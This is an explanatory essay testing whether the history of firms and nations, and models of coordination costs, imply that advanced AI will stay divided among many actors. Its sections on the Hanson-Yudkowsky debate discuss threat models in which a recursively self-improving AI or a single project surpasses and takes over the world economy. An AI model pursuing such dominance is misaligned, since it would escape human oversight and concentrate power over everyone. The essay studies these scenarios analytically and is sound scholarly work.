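# Why no firm or nation has dominated the world economy, and what that implies for AI

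## The argument that AI will stay divided among many actors

Economists and AI researchers have argued since at least the late 1990s about whether advanced AI would leave power with one actor or with many. A common argument draws on the history of companies and countries, which have grown very large without any one of them coming to run the world economy. Some economists expect the same of AI systems and the firms that build them. Critics reply that software able to copy and redesign itself may not face the obstacles that stopped human organizations.

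A singleton is a single actor that makes decisions at the scale of the whole world and that no rival can constrain. It could be a world government, a company or an AI system. In a multipolar outcome, several or many independent actors hold comparable, though not necessarily equal, power. A world with two superpowers and a dozen giant firms is multipolar. A hegemon is a firm or state so strong that no rival or coalition of rivals can effectively constrain it. A hegemon in only one region or industry is not a singleton, because it may face equals elsewhere.

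"Returns to scale" describes how output per unit of input changes as an organization grows. Suppose a company doubles its staff, machines and materials. Returns are increasing if its output more than doubles, constant if output exactly doubles, and decreasing if output rises by less. A company with increasing returns at every size could undersell all its smaller competitors and would tend to absorb its market. If returns start to decrease at some size, smaller competitors can survive. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether returns would start to decrease before one organization made up the whole world economy.

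In outline, the argument for a multipolar outcome runs like this:

1. No firm or nation has dominated the world economy.
2. Identifiable causes explain why none has.
3. Those causes will also act on AI systems and on the organizations that run them.
4. So AI will remain many competing actors.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. For premise 2, the causes usually proposed are the cost of coordinating people inside one organization, their conflicting aims, central managers' lack of local knowledge, the gains from trading with outsiders, the difficulty of outgrowing everyone else for long, and resistance from rivals and governments.

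Most of the argument's problems lie in premise 3, which is too weak as worded to support the conclusion. A cause can apply to AI but have only a small effect. An organization stops growing roughly where the drawbacks of size catch up with the advantages, so if AI halved the cost of coordination, firms would probably become larger and fewer, though not necessarily merge into one. If AI removed that cost altogether, some other drawback would have to limit their growth. The conclusion therefore needs the stronger claim that the causes together will still halt growth well short of the whole world. How the causes combine also matters. If any one of them was enough to stop a firm or nation from dominating, an AI system would have to overcome them all, but if it took several at once, weakening one or two might be enough.

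### Three versions of the argument

People who draw conclusions about AI from human organizations tend to treat three different arguments as the same argument, but evidence against one may not weaken the others.

The simplest argument is that nobody has taken over so far, so the next contender probably won't either. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will stay decentralized. He made this argument to Richard Hanania in the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), saying that world history should give us a very low prior for one system suddenly improving itself past everyone else. He added that firms are already "superintelligences" of a sort, and they improve slowly.

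The inference from history rests on fewer trials than the length of history suggests. According to Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), small tribes were largely self-sufficient until a few centuries ago, so for most of the human past there was no integrated world economy to dominate. The relevant record covers only a few hundred years, and every contender in it was an organization of human beings.

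The causal version of the argument rests on the limits on size that produced the historical record. It is harder to defend than the version based on the record alone, because its defenders have to name those limits and show that they also apply to AI. But it gives some warning of when it would fail. For example, if coordination costs limit the size of firms, researchers can measure those costs among AI copies (instances of one trained model, with identical weights, running at the same time) to see whether the limit still holds.

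Hanson also bases an argument on the internal structure of AI systems. He expects them to have many specialized parts, each good at a narrow range of tasks and trading with the others for what it needs, much as firms do. Unlike the causal argument, this one does not show that the parts would have different owners and so be separate actors. A single company can own ten thousand specialized programs, just as one car maker can have hundreds of departments. Whether the parts would have different owners depends on the causal question of what keeps firms from taking over their suppliers.

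### Hanson's case

*Dreams of Autarky* already contains the core of this argument. Hanson thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. He used the term "local singularity" for a scenario in which one small group makes sudden advances that help it make further advances, until it can take over everything. For that to happen, progress in the group's field must depend on almost nothing outside the field and must be enough on its own to overpower the world. Hanson wrote that no technology so far had met these conditions. In chip design, his example of the normal case, making chips smaller keeps getting harder, and the work continues because a richer world can spend more on it.

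Robin Hanson developed the case in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought a self-improving machine might quickly surpass the rest of the world, which the two men called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an e-book, collects the posts.

Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has picked out a set of tools that help improve one another. Tool A helps make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. When such loops are short and the help is strong, the tools can improve quickly for a while. UberTool plans to run its loop in private, selling little more than a few minor patents, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out fast, and he counted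 at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand professionals in San Francisco a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. One team is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his group might take over the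 world. But if most progress comes from small insights scattered over many people, a group that shuts itself off loses more than it gains.

Hanson then listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others in a race to build the next version of a product. The gap widens if competitors start with unequal resources, if each win makes the next more likely, if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if users want whatever product other users have. It narrows if firms need inputs from each other, if information leaks, if competitors share standards, if each can occupy its own niche, or if antitrust authorities intervene. He granted that the gap has sometimes been total, since the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps, mainly, he thought, because information leaked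 more easily. He therefore considered takeover possible but thought the conditions for it had become rarer.

Another post from the debate, *Is The City-ularity Near?*, compares a mind to a city. Both have many parts that depend on one another in intricate ways, and nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once, so both improve best in small steps.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) makes the fullest comparison between AI and firms. It likens the fear of one giant AI to Marx and Engels's mistaken expectation that a single monopolist would take over each industry and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Hanson wrote that most scholars today do not think even unregulated firms would become huge. A firm benefits from doing work itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract with an outsider. Otherwise,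 smaller firms tend to be more efficient. (Ronald Coase's theory of the firm is the classic account of which work firms do themselves and which they buy from others.) Hanson drew support from Eric Drexler, a technologist who had just published a long report describing advanced AI as a collection of narrow services, often from separate suppliers, with no single agent in charge.

"Lumpy" in that post's title has two senses. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few big jumps, which would favour whoever makes the jump. Tasks are lumpy if one system does a wide range of them much better than many separate systems could. Critics whom Hanson quoted focused on whether tasks are lumpy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that in deep learning a system trained as a whole beats one assembled from designed components. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected that many complex tasks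 do not split neatly, and that it would probably be more efficient to merge services needing similar faculties. Peter McCluskey, a blogger mildly persuaded by Drexler, still thought modularity seemed less important in machine learning than in ordinary software. Hanson answered that the best learning systems of the day had plenty of internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need more.

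Events since then have favoured Shah and Ngo's view of how tasks would be divided among AI systems, and Hanson's view of how AI would be divided among actors. The leading AI products are now general models that use one set of weights to translate, write programs and answer scientific questions, whereas Drexler had pictured a separate service for each task. So far, though, several companies in more than one country compete to sell such models, which suggests that an AI system's internal structure is a poor guide to how many actors own such systems.

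In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. AI has since advanced far faster than that forecast suggested. The error does not refute the argument, because none of the three premises includes a date, and many small gains can add up quickly if enough people are working on them. But it is some reason to put less trust in his judgment of how far past patterns will continue.

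### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added more. One of the factors he focused on most was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not.

Engelbart's engineers may have worked somewhat faster with a mouse and a hypertext system, but the same human brains still did the designing. A firm can likewise hire, reorganize and buy better equipment, but the people making its decisions remain about as clever as before. When an AI system designs a better AI system, however, it improves the designer, and the better system can do the next round of design. If this is right, a self-improving mind differs in kind from a firm, and we can infer little about it from the slow growth of firms.

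Yudkowsky also objected to the choice of precedents. He asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier occasions when a takeover of the world had succeeded, by which he meant the first self-copying life and the human brain. He ruled out farming and industry as answers. Induction cannot settle whether to reason from the history of companies and empires, which contains no takeovers, or from a history that goes back to the origin of life, which contains at least two.

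Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of human toolmakers. Their disagreement depended on whether improvement inside one AI project feeds back on itself faster than rivals can copy it or find improvements of their own. Yudkowsky had pointed to a mechanism that firms lack, but its existence does not establish how strong it is, and each further improvement might also be harder to find than the last. Writing at Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson on this point. He doubted that a superintelligence would come at all, but thought that if one did, it would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner".

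### What the analogy with firms needs

The analogy with firms supports the conclusion that AI will stay divided only if AI shares the feature that keeps firms limited and has no other feature that cancels its effect. Firms and AI systems both pursue goals, use resources and contain many parts, but these similarities alone don't show that AI will be limited in the same way.

Land animals make a useful comparison. No living land animal weighs much more than an elephant, partly because an animal that grows without changing its proportions gains weight faster than its legs gain strength. Blue whales weigh more than ten times as much as elephants because water supports their weight. Someone who knew only the sizes of land animals might not expect this. Whales still have to find enough food, which also limits their size. Predicting how large a whale can grow therefore requires knowing which limit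 water removes and which one applies next.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar point against Hanson's habit of extending long-run trends, questioning what rule of inference justifies it. Its test case is whether a single 100-megaton nuclear bomb dropped on New York City would cause human extinction. A sensible person would answer by working out the effects of the blast, fires and fallout, and the fact that no earlier bomb had caused extinction would add little. By the same standard, the causal version of the argument about AI deserves more weight than the inductive one, though each cause needs its own support.

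### The dispute of August 2026

The question reached the business press in August 2026 through a remark that Anthropic, an AI developer, denies. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company might at some point be the only private company in the world. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reported that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called the statement "completely false". Baker thanked him for setting the record straight, then added that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of it and believed it.

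Anthropic's communications chief also rejected the story (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. The remark is secondhand and Anthropic denies it, so it is no evidence of what Amodei believes. Even if he had said it, it would be weak evidence about the world economy.

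Amodei replied publicly on the social network X that AI is "structurally" a technology that tends to concentrate power. He attributed this to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data. He thought open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help only somewhat, because they shift power towards whoever has the most computing capacity and chips. He thought fair institutions could counter this tendency, and said Anthropic favoured rules that slow the leading developers while sparing smaller ones.

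According to Kahn, Amodei also said that a tendency to concentrate economic power was very different from a future with only one or a few companies. This distinction is sound. Scaling laws give large AI developers a size advantage that Hanson's comparison with ordinary firms leaves out, which counts against a careless reading of premise 3. But such an advantage can leave an industry with a handful of firms rather than one. Amodei listed the leading AI developers among those who would hold the power, and perhaps also the hardware providers, whose chips the developers need to train their models.

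## How large firms and nations have become

No firm has come close to running the world economy. A few nations have produced a quarter or more of the world's output, although no government controlled all of its country's output. If the largest firms have stayed below one percent of the world economy, AI could loosen the limits on their size a great deal before any of them dominated it.

### The largest firms today

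The American retailer Walmart is the world's largest private employer, with about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in 1,700 of the world's workers. That share is based on about 3.6 billion people in work, which follows from the International Labour Organization's projection that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be unemployed in 2026, as UN News (2026) reported. The 500 companies with the largest revenues together employ 70.2 million people, according to Fortune (2026), or about 2% of the world's workers.

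Amazon has just passed Walmart in revenue, with $716.9 billion in 2025 against $713.2 billion. World output that year was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Amazon's revenue equalled 0.6% of world output, but its share of that output is smaller, because revenue includes the value of what a firm buys from other firms.

Dividing a firm's revenue by gross domestic product (GDP) overstates the firm's share of the economy, because revenue includes the value of its suppliers' work. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $3. Their revenues add up to $6, but the economy has produced only $3 worth of bread. GDP is instead a sum of value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs. In this example, each business adds $1.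 McKesson and Alphabet each had about $403 billion in revenue in 2025, but McKesson is a drug wholesaler that passes most of the money on to manufacturers, whereas Alphabet, Google's parent company, does much more of the work itself.

Fortune noted that the 500 companies' combined revenue of $43.1 trillion was more than a third of the world's GDP. Their share of value added is far lower. Value added consists mostly of wages and profits, plus depreciation, interest and some taxes. The companies made $3.39 trillion in profit. If each employee cost them $50,000 a year, which is only a guess, wages would come to another $3.5 trillion, and wages and profits together would be about 6% of world output. Even if the remaining items added half as much again, the 500 firms' combined share would be about 9%.

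Firms sometimes rise quickly. Amazon entered the Fortune 500, the magazine's list of American companies, at number 492 a little over 20 years ago and has since reached the top. Only three other companies (General Motors, ExxonMobil and Walmart) have led the list in its 72 years, according to GeekWire's *Amazon knocks Walmart from the top spot on Fortune 500*. Some of them led for many years without gaining control of the wider economy.

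### Standard Oil and the East India Company

A firm can dominate one industry and still be a small part of the economy. Around 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining. Its share had fallen to roughly two-thirds by the time the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Refining was a modest part of the American economy even at the company's peak, and skill at making kerosene gave the company no obvious advantage in growing wheat or making shoes.

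The English East India Company reached further than any other firm. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and by the early 19th century it governed most of India with an army of some 200,000 men. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that India produced about 16% of world output in 1820. The company taxed that output but did not organize its production, and Indian farmers and weavers worked much as they had before. It also answered to the British government, which took over its territories in 1858. Still, sales alone can understate a firm's possible reach, since most of the company's power came from its army and its right to collect taxes.

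### What the spread of firm sizes shows

If all firms faced the same size limit, we might expect many to cluster just below it. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) found no such clustering in census counts of American firms for 1997. Some earlier studies had used only publicly traded companies, which averaged 4,605 employees and were unrepresentative of other firms.

Axtell fitted the formula

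Pr(S ≥ s) = (s₀/s)^α

where the left side is the share of firms with at least s employees, s₀ is the smallest firm size, and α sets how fast large firms thin out. The fit gave an α of about 1.01 for employees and 1.04 for revenue. With α equal to 1, the pattern is known as a Zipf distribution, and the share of firms above a given size falls as 1/s. Doubling the size halves the number of firms that reach it.

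Axtell's size classes triple at each step, so under the 1/s rule each step up should leave a third as many firms. Each row of the table counts all firms in that size class or larger, and the last column applies the rule starting from the 7,408 firms in the first row.

| Employees, at least | Firms in 1997 | Firms the 1/s rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 7,408 (starting point) |
| 3,281 | 2,499 | 2,469 |
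| 9,842 | 842 | 823 |
| 29,525 | 232 | 274 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 91 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 30 |
| 797,162 | 0 | 10 |

The rule fits very well up to about 10,000 employees, but above that it predicts more firms than there are. Axtell's regression used logarithms of the counts, so a gap of this size has little effect on the overall fit. We would see this shortage of very large firms if the drawbacks of size grew with size. But the top rows contain few firms, and the empty row was not a fixed limit, since Walmart now employs about 1.6 million people in the United States.

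The 1/s rule also weakens premise 2 of the argument for a multipolar outcome, that identifiable causes explain why no firm has dominated. Under an exact Zipf distribution, the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. The largest firm's share of all employment is then 1 divided by (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), where N is the number of firms. For the 4.8 million firms in Axtell's data, that share is about 6%. So an economy can lack a dominant firm even without a limit on firm size.

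Whether the real economy is like that depends on what produces the distribution. Models in which firms grow by random percentages, with the same average rate for large and small firms, can generate something close to it. Axtell complained that such models contain no economic variables and so explain little. The same smooth spread could also arise if every firm had its own limit, set by its product or its managers' ability. The data rule out a common ceiling at some modest size, but they don't show what stops a particular firm from growing. Axtell (2006) pointed out in *Firm Sizes* that a "typical" firm is hard to define under this distribution, so the data don't offer a natural size to explain either.

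### Rising concentration

It takes data from many years to show whether the limits on firm size are changing. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitized a century of American tax statistics for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. The largest 0.1% of corporations raised their share of all corporate assets from 47% in the early 1930s to 88% in 2018, and the largest 1% raised theirs from 70% to 97%. In manufacturing, the top 100 firms held around 20% of assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

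In 2020, David Autor and colleagues drew attention to rising concentration within American industries since the 1980s, and many economists looked for a recent cause. Kwon and colleagues' longer series makes a purely recent cause less convincing, because it shows that manufacturing and mining concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services, retail and wholesale mostly after.

Large firms have gained share for a hundred years, which suggests that the limits on firm size are not fixed. Economists have proposed several explanations, including new technology. But the top 0.1% of firms includes thousands of companies, and Kwon and colleagues noted that studies of only a few giants, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. A larger national share also doesn't always mean less competition. When a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, the chain's national share rises,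 but the town's shoppers have more choice. In the United States, big firms have displaced small ones, but there is much less sign of one firm displacing the other big ones.

### The largest national economies

Nations have held much larger shares of world output than firms, though the historical figures are rough. By Maddison's estimates, China under the Qing dynasty produced about 33% of world output in 1820, Britain about 9% in 1870, and the United States about 27% in 1950. India, Britain's largest possession, produced about 12% in 1870, which brings their combined share to about a fifth. The American economy overtook the whole British Empire's around 1916, according to *List of countries by GDP (nominal)*.

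Qing China had no national accounts, so Maddison multiplied an estimated population of 381 million by an assumed income of $600 a head in 1990 prices. If the true income was $500, China's share of world output drops to 29%. Popular accounts often credit the United States with half of world output in 1945, but that figure is closer to its share of manufacturing than of the whole economy, and the war had wrecked most competing economies by then.

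Estimates for the present also depend on the method. At market exchange rates, the United States should produce $31.8 trillion of the world's $123.6 trillion in 2026, or about 26%, according to IMF projections used in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. On that measure the United States leads China by $11.2 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which values the same haircut or bag of rice equally in every country, China leads by $11.7 trillion, according to Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026). China's share of the IMF's figure for world output at purchasing power parity is then about 20%, and the United States' share is about 14%. Maddison's estimates also use purchasing power parity, so America's 27% in 1950 should be compared with 14%, not 26%.

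A nation can produce a large share of the world's output without having power over other nations. In 1820 China's economy was a third of the world's, mostly because China had more than a third of the world's people. It was more than six times the size of Britain's, yet China lost the First Opium War to Britain two decades later. A nation's output also comes from millions of separate firms and households. The American government does not decide what the American economy makes in the way that Amazon's managers decide what Amazon does, so comparing a nation's share of output with a firm's overstates how much central control the nation has.

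### Where the AI companies stand

The leading AI companies are still small on this scale, but no firms of their size have grown much faster. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's share-listing documents, which Nolan (2026) reported on in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion that quarter, nearly three times as much as a year before. The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so the gap between them is uncertain.

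Over a full year, those quarterly figures would come to $108 billion, or less than 0.1% of the $126.3 trillion the IMF projects for world output in 2026. Anthropic has kept growing since, and its run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about a ninth of Amazon's 2025 revenue.

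In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth has since slowed from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year.

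Revenue also overstates these companies' share of output because they pay others for much of their computing power. Anthropic's operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue, and the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing. Contract discounts and price cuts on new models also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, which suggests that customers had alternatives. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is much more than its sales alone would suggest, but the valuation reflects all the profits investors expect in future, so it isn't comparable to one year of world output.

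### How much the record can prove

The first premise is true, but it rests on a small sample. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the August dispute, gives the East India Company, Genghis Khan and Napoleon as examples of failed global hegemons. Suppose that, on a generous count, there have been ten serious contenders. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next contender a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. That is 1 in 12, or about 8%, after ten failures, and about 2% after fifty. Neither figure is negligible for an event of this size, and both assume that the next contender resembles the earlier ones.

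The cases are not independent either. There is only one connected world economy, and contenders in the same period often obstructed each other, so Napoleon's defeat and Britain's rise are partly the same event. Lasting dominance by one firm or nation could also arise only once, and the record before then would contain only failures, as ours does.

Before a world economy existed, some regional economies came under one ruler. The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC and formed a single Chinese empire. The dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the Han rebuilt the empire, and later dynasties reunited China several times after it broke apart. Rome absorbed every state on the Mediterranean and held nearly the whole coastline for some four centuries. If each region counts as a trial, the success rate is well above zero, even though messages travelled no faster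 than a horse or a ship. But in both empires, farmers and merchants made most of the decisions about what to produce, so Rome and Qin are better precedents for a world government than for one organization that does all the world's work.

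## Why coordination costs limit the size of human firms

The spread of firm sizes doesn't explain what stops a particular firm from growing. Economists usually begin with the question of why firms exist at all, which Coase (1937) raised in *The Nature of the Firm*. Economists of his day described prices as moving workers and materials to wherever they are worth most. Inside a firm, though, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells them to. Coase's explanation was that using a market involves transaction costs, because a buyer has to find a seller, bargain, check the work and enforce the deal. An employer avoids many of these costs by signing one contract under which an employee agrees, within limits, to follow instructions.

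But if firms save the cost of using markets, Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He answered that organizing one more task tends to cost more as a firm grows. The manager has more to arrange and makes more mistakes about where to put people and machines. Staff may also become more expensive, since some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task costs it as much as buying the task on the market, or as much as another firm would spend organizing it. The size at which the in-house cost reaches the market cost is called the Coasean ceiling.

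Suppose a furniture maker pays $100 in transaction costs for each task it buys from outside, on top of the price of the work. Organizing its first task in-house costs $2, the second $4, the third $6 and so on. It should take on 50 tasks, because the fiftieth costs $100 to organize. Now suppose it could buy a supplier that has the same costs and spends $2,550 organizing 50 tasks of its own. These would become the furniture maker's tasks 51 to 100, which would cost $7,550 to organize. The takeover pays only if it saves more than $5,000 in transaction costs between the two firms.

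The firm in this example has a size limit because the cost of organizing each task rises as the firm grows. If every task cost a flat $80 to organize, the firm could grow without limit. Coase saw that cheap markets alone would not keep firms separate. Even if some tasks were always cheaper to buy than to manage, one firm could still manage all the rest.

In a footnote about the telephone, Coase added that most inventions change both organizing costs and transaction costs. Halving the furniture maker's organizing costs doubles its ceiling to 100 tasks, but halving transaction costs as well brings the ceiling back to 50. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect AI agents to cut the cost of dealing with outside specialists so much that firms shrink in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They concede that AI also makes monitoring and reporting inside firms cheaper, which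 would favour larger ones. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for the kind of firm they describe.

Coase said little about why organizing costs rise, or how fast. Later economists proposed several mechanisms.

### Losses between layers of management

A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm adds layers. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that each added layer weakens the control of those at the top. He drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or drawing along a chain. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch, an owl had become a recognizable cat.

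If subordinates at every layer of a firm carry out the same fraction *a* of their superior's intentions, the fraction that reaches the bottom of a firm with *n* layers is *a*ⁿ⁻¹, because there are *n* − 1 handovers. If every manager has ten subordinates, a firm with seven layers has about 1.1 million people, roughly half of Walmart's staff. After its six handovers, 53% of what the chief executive intended remains if *a* is 0.9, and 94% if *a* is 0.99.

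Oliver Williamson stressed that a firm's leaders would lose some control even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing. Part of the loss occurs because information gets garbled as it passes through the hierarchy. The rest occurs because a chief executive who is already fully occupied can follow a new division only by giving less attention to the old ones.

Each new layer multiplies the workforce by *s*, the number of subordinates per manager, but multiplies useful output by only *a* × *s*. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, Williamson's formula for net revenue appears as

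(P − r)(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β)

Here P is the price of a unit of output, r is the cost of materials per unit, w₀ is a production worker's wage, and β is the ratio of pay at one layer to pay at the layer below. The first term is income after materials and the second is the wage bill. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives the best number of handovers:

n* − 1 = ln[((P − r)/w₀) × (1 − β/s) × (ln(as)/ln s)] / ln(1/a)

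The bracket compares what workers bring in with what they and their managers cost. When the fraction lost at each handover is small, the divisor, ln(1/a), is close to that fraction, so halving the loss roughly doubles the best number of handovers. Each extra handover multiplies the workforce by *s*. The best number also rises with *s*, because a firm with wider spans needs fewer managers per worker.

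In the table below, a worker whose instructions arrive intact brings in twice the production wage after the cost of materials, and each layer earns 1.5 times as much as the one below. The formula doesn't require a whole number of layers, so it can give a fractional number of handovers.

| Subordinates per manager | Best size if each handover loses 10% | Best size if each handover loses 5% |
|---|---|---|
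| 5 | 2.6 handovers, about 60 production workers | 5.9 handovers, about 14,000 |
| 10 | 4.6 handovers, about 39,000 | 9.9 handovers, about 8 billion |
| 20 | 5.5 handovers, about 14 million | 11.7 handovers, over a quadrillion |

With ten subordinates per manager, cutting control loss from 10% to 5% raises a firm's best size from that of a large company to more than twice the world's working population. These figures are not forecasts, because the formula holds the price fixed however much the firm sells, and a real firm would flood its markets long before reaching that size. The formula also lets *s* vary without changing *a*, although a manager with twenty subordinates has less time for each than a manager with five. Still, in this model a modest improvement in communication is enough to make demand or some other obstacle, rather than control loss, the limit on the firm's size. This sensitivity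 is also a reason to doubt that control loss alone sets the size of human firms. If it did, small differences in how well firms communicate should have made some firms thousands of times larger than others in the same line of business.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to estimate the number of layers in the hierarchies of more than 3,100 American public firms, and found an average of ten. If each of the nine handovers between layers lost 10% of what was passed on, only 39% of the chief executive's intentions would reach the bottom layer. Firms with more layers had higher administrative costs but also better operating performance. Either the loss per handover is usually well below 10%, or those firms get something valuable from their extra layers.

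Economists also disagree about whether control loss limits size at all. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) modelled it as a problem of supervision and found that it limits a firm only if employees know when they are being monitored. If they cannot tell, the hierarchy can grow taller without limit. Hugh van der Mandele and Arjen van Witteloostuijn reject this result, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz are right that surprise inspections can deter shirking, inspections cannot restore information that an honest employee has misunderstood.

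Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss and a perfectly obedient worker exchanging slightly garbled orders and reports for 100 rounds. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently. They concluded that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. But in an earlier version, where the quality of the reports fell in proportion to the quality of the orders, control never collapsed. It collapsed only after they made the reports worsen faster. They had some experimental grounds for this change, since people distort material more when it makes less sense to them, but their conclusion depends heavily on it.

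### The manager's time and knowledge

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, tied the size of a firm to the talent of the person running it. In his model each firm has one manager, and the people with the most managerial talent run the largest firms. Leaving out capital, a simple version makes output equal to *xm*^θ, where *x* is the manager's talent and *m* is the number of employees. The exponent θ is below 1 because the manager's attention spreads more thinly as the firm grows. If each employee costs a wage *w*, profit is highest at

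m* = (θx/w)^(1/(1 − θ))

With θ at 0.8, a manager who is 10% more talented employs 61% more people. With θ at 0.9, the same manager employs 159% more. As θ approaches 1, the limit on size disappears. Luis Garicano, an economist who later built a model of hierarchies, points out that Robert Lucas used a power function like this one because no other form lets large and small firms grow at the same average percentage rate. Real firms roughly follow this pattern, and random-growth models of firm size assume it.

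Lucas assumed that managers' attention is limited but did not model how they use it. In Garicano's 2000 model, managers use it to answer workers' questions. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass rarer ones up to managers, so the firm does not have to train everyone to handle everything. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) sets out a simplified version of the model and tests it.

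Suppose that helping with all of one worker's problems would take a quarter of a manager's day. If workers can solve 80% of their problems alone, each takes up 5% of the manager's day, so one manager can support 20 workers. If a good database lets workers solve 90%, the manager can support 40. Faster communication that halves the time per question would also raise the number from 20 to 40 if nothing else changed. But the firm may then decide to train workers less. If they can now solve only 60% of their problems, the manager can again support only 20.

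Employees should therefore make more decisions themselves when information becomes easier to look up, and refer more decisions to their superiors when communication becomes easier.

### The cost of combining specialists

Larger groups can divide work more finely, which makes each member more skilled at a narrower job. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, Becker and Murphy (1994) weighed this gain against the cost of coordinating specialists, which includes breakdowns, misleading messages and conflicts of interest. In their model, net output per person is B(n) − C(n), where *n* is team size, B is the benefit of specialization and C is the cost of coordination. Net output per person is highest at the size where adding a member raises B and C by the same amount.

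For example, suppose that in a team of *n* people, the benefit per person is 20√*n* and the coordination cost per person is *n*. The net benefit per person is then highest with 100 members. If the coordination cost doubles to 2*n*, it is highest with only 25.

Children's doctors illustrate the trade-off. If each treated a single disease, they would know more about it, but parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors. Treating liver disease or cancer takes so much knowledge that specialists are worth the extra visits. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy expected teams to grow as knowledge grows, because there is more to gain from specializing. At most about 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American physicians in the late twentieth.

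A "team" in this model can include people at many firms. The companies that supply General Motors with car doors belong to the team that makes its cars. Becker and Murphy's limit therefore applies to how finely people divide their work and does not determine how many owners the team has. If contracts between firms become cheaper, the team can grow while the firms in it shrink.

### What computers and networks changed

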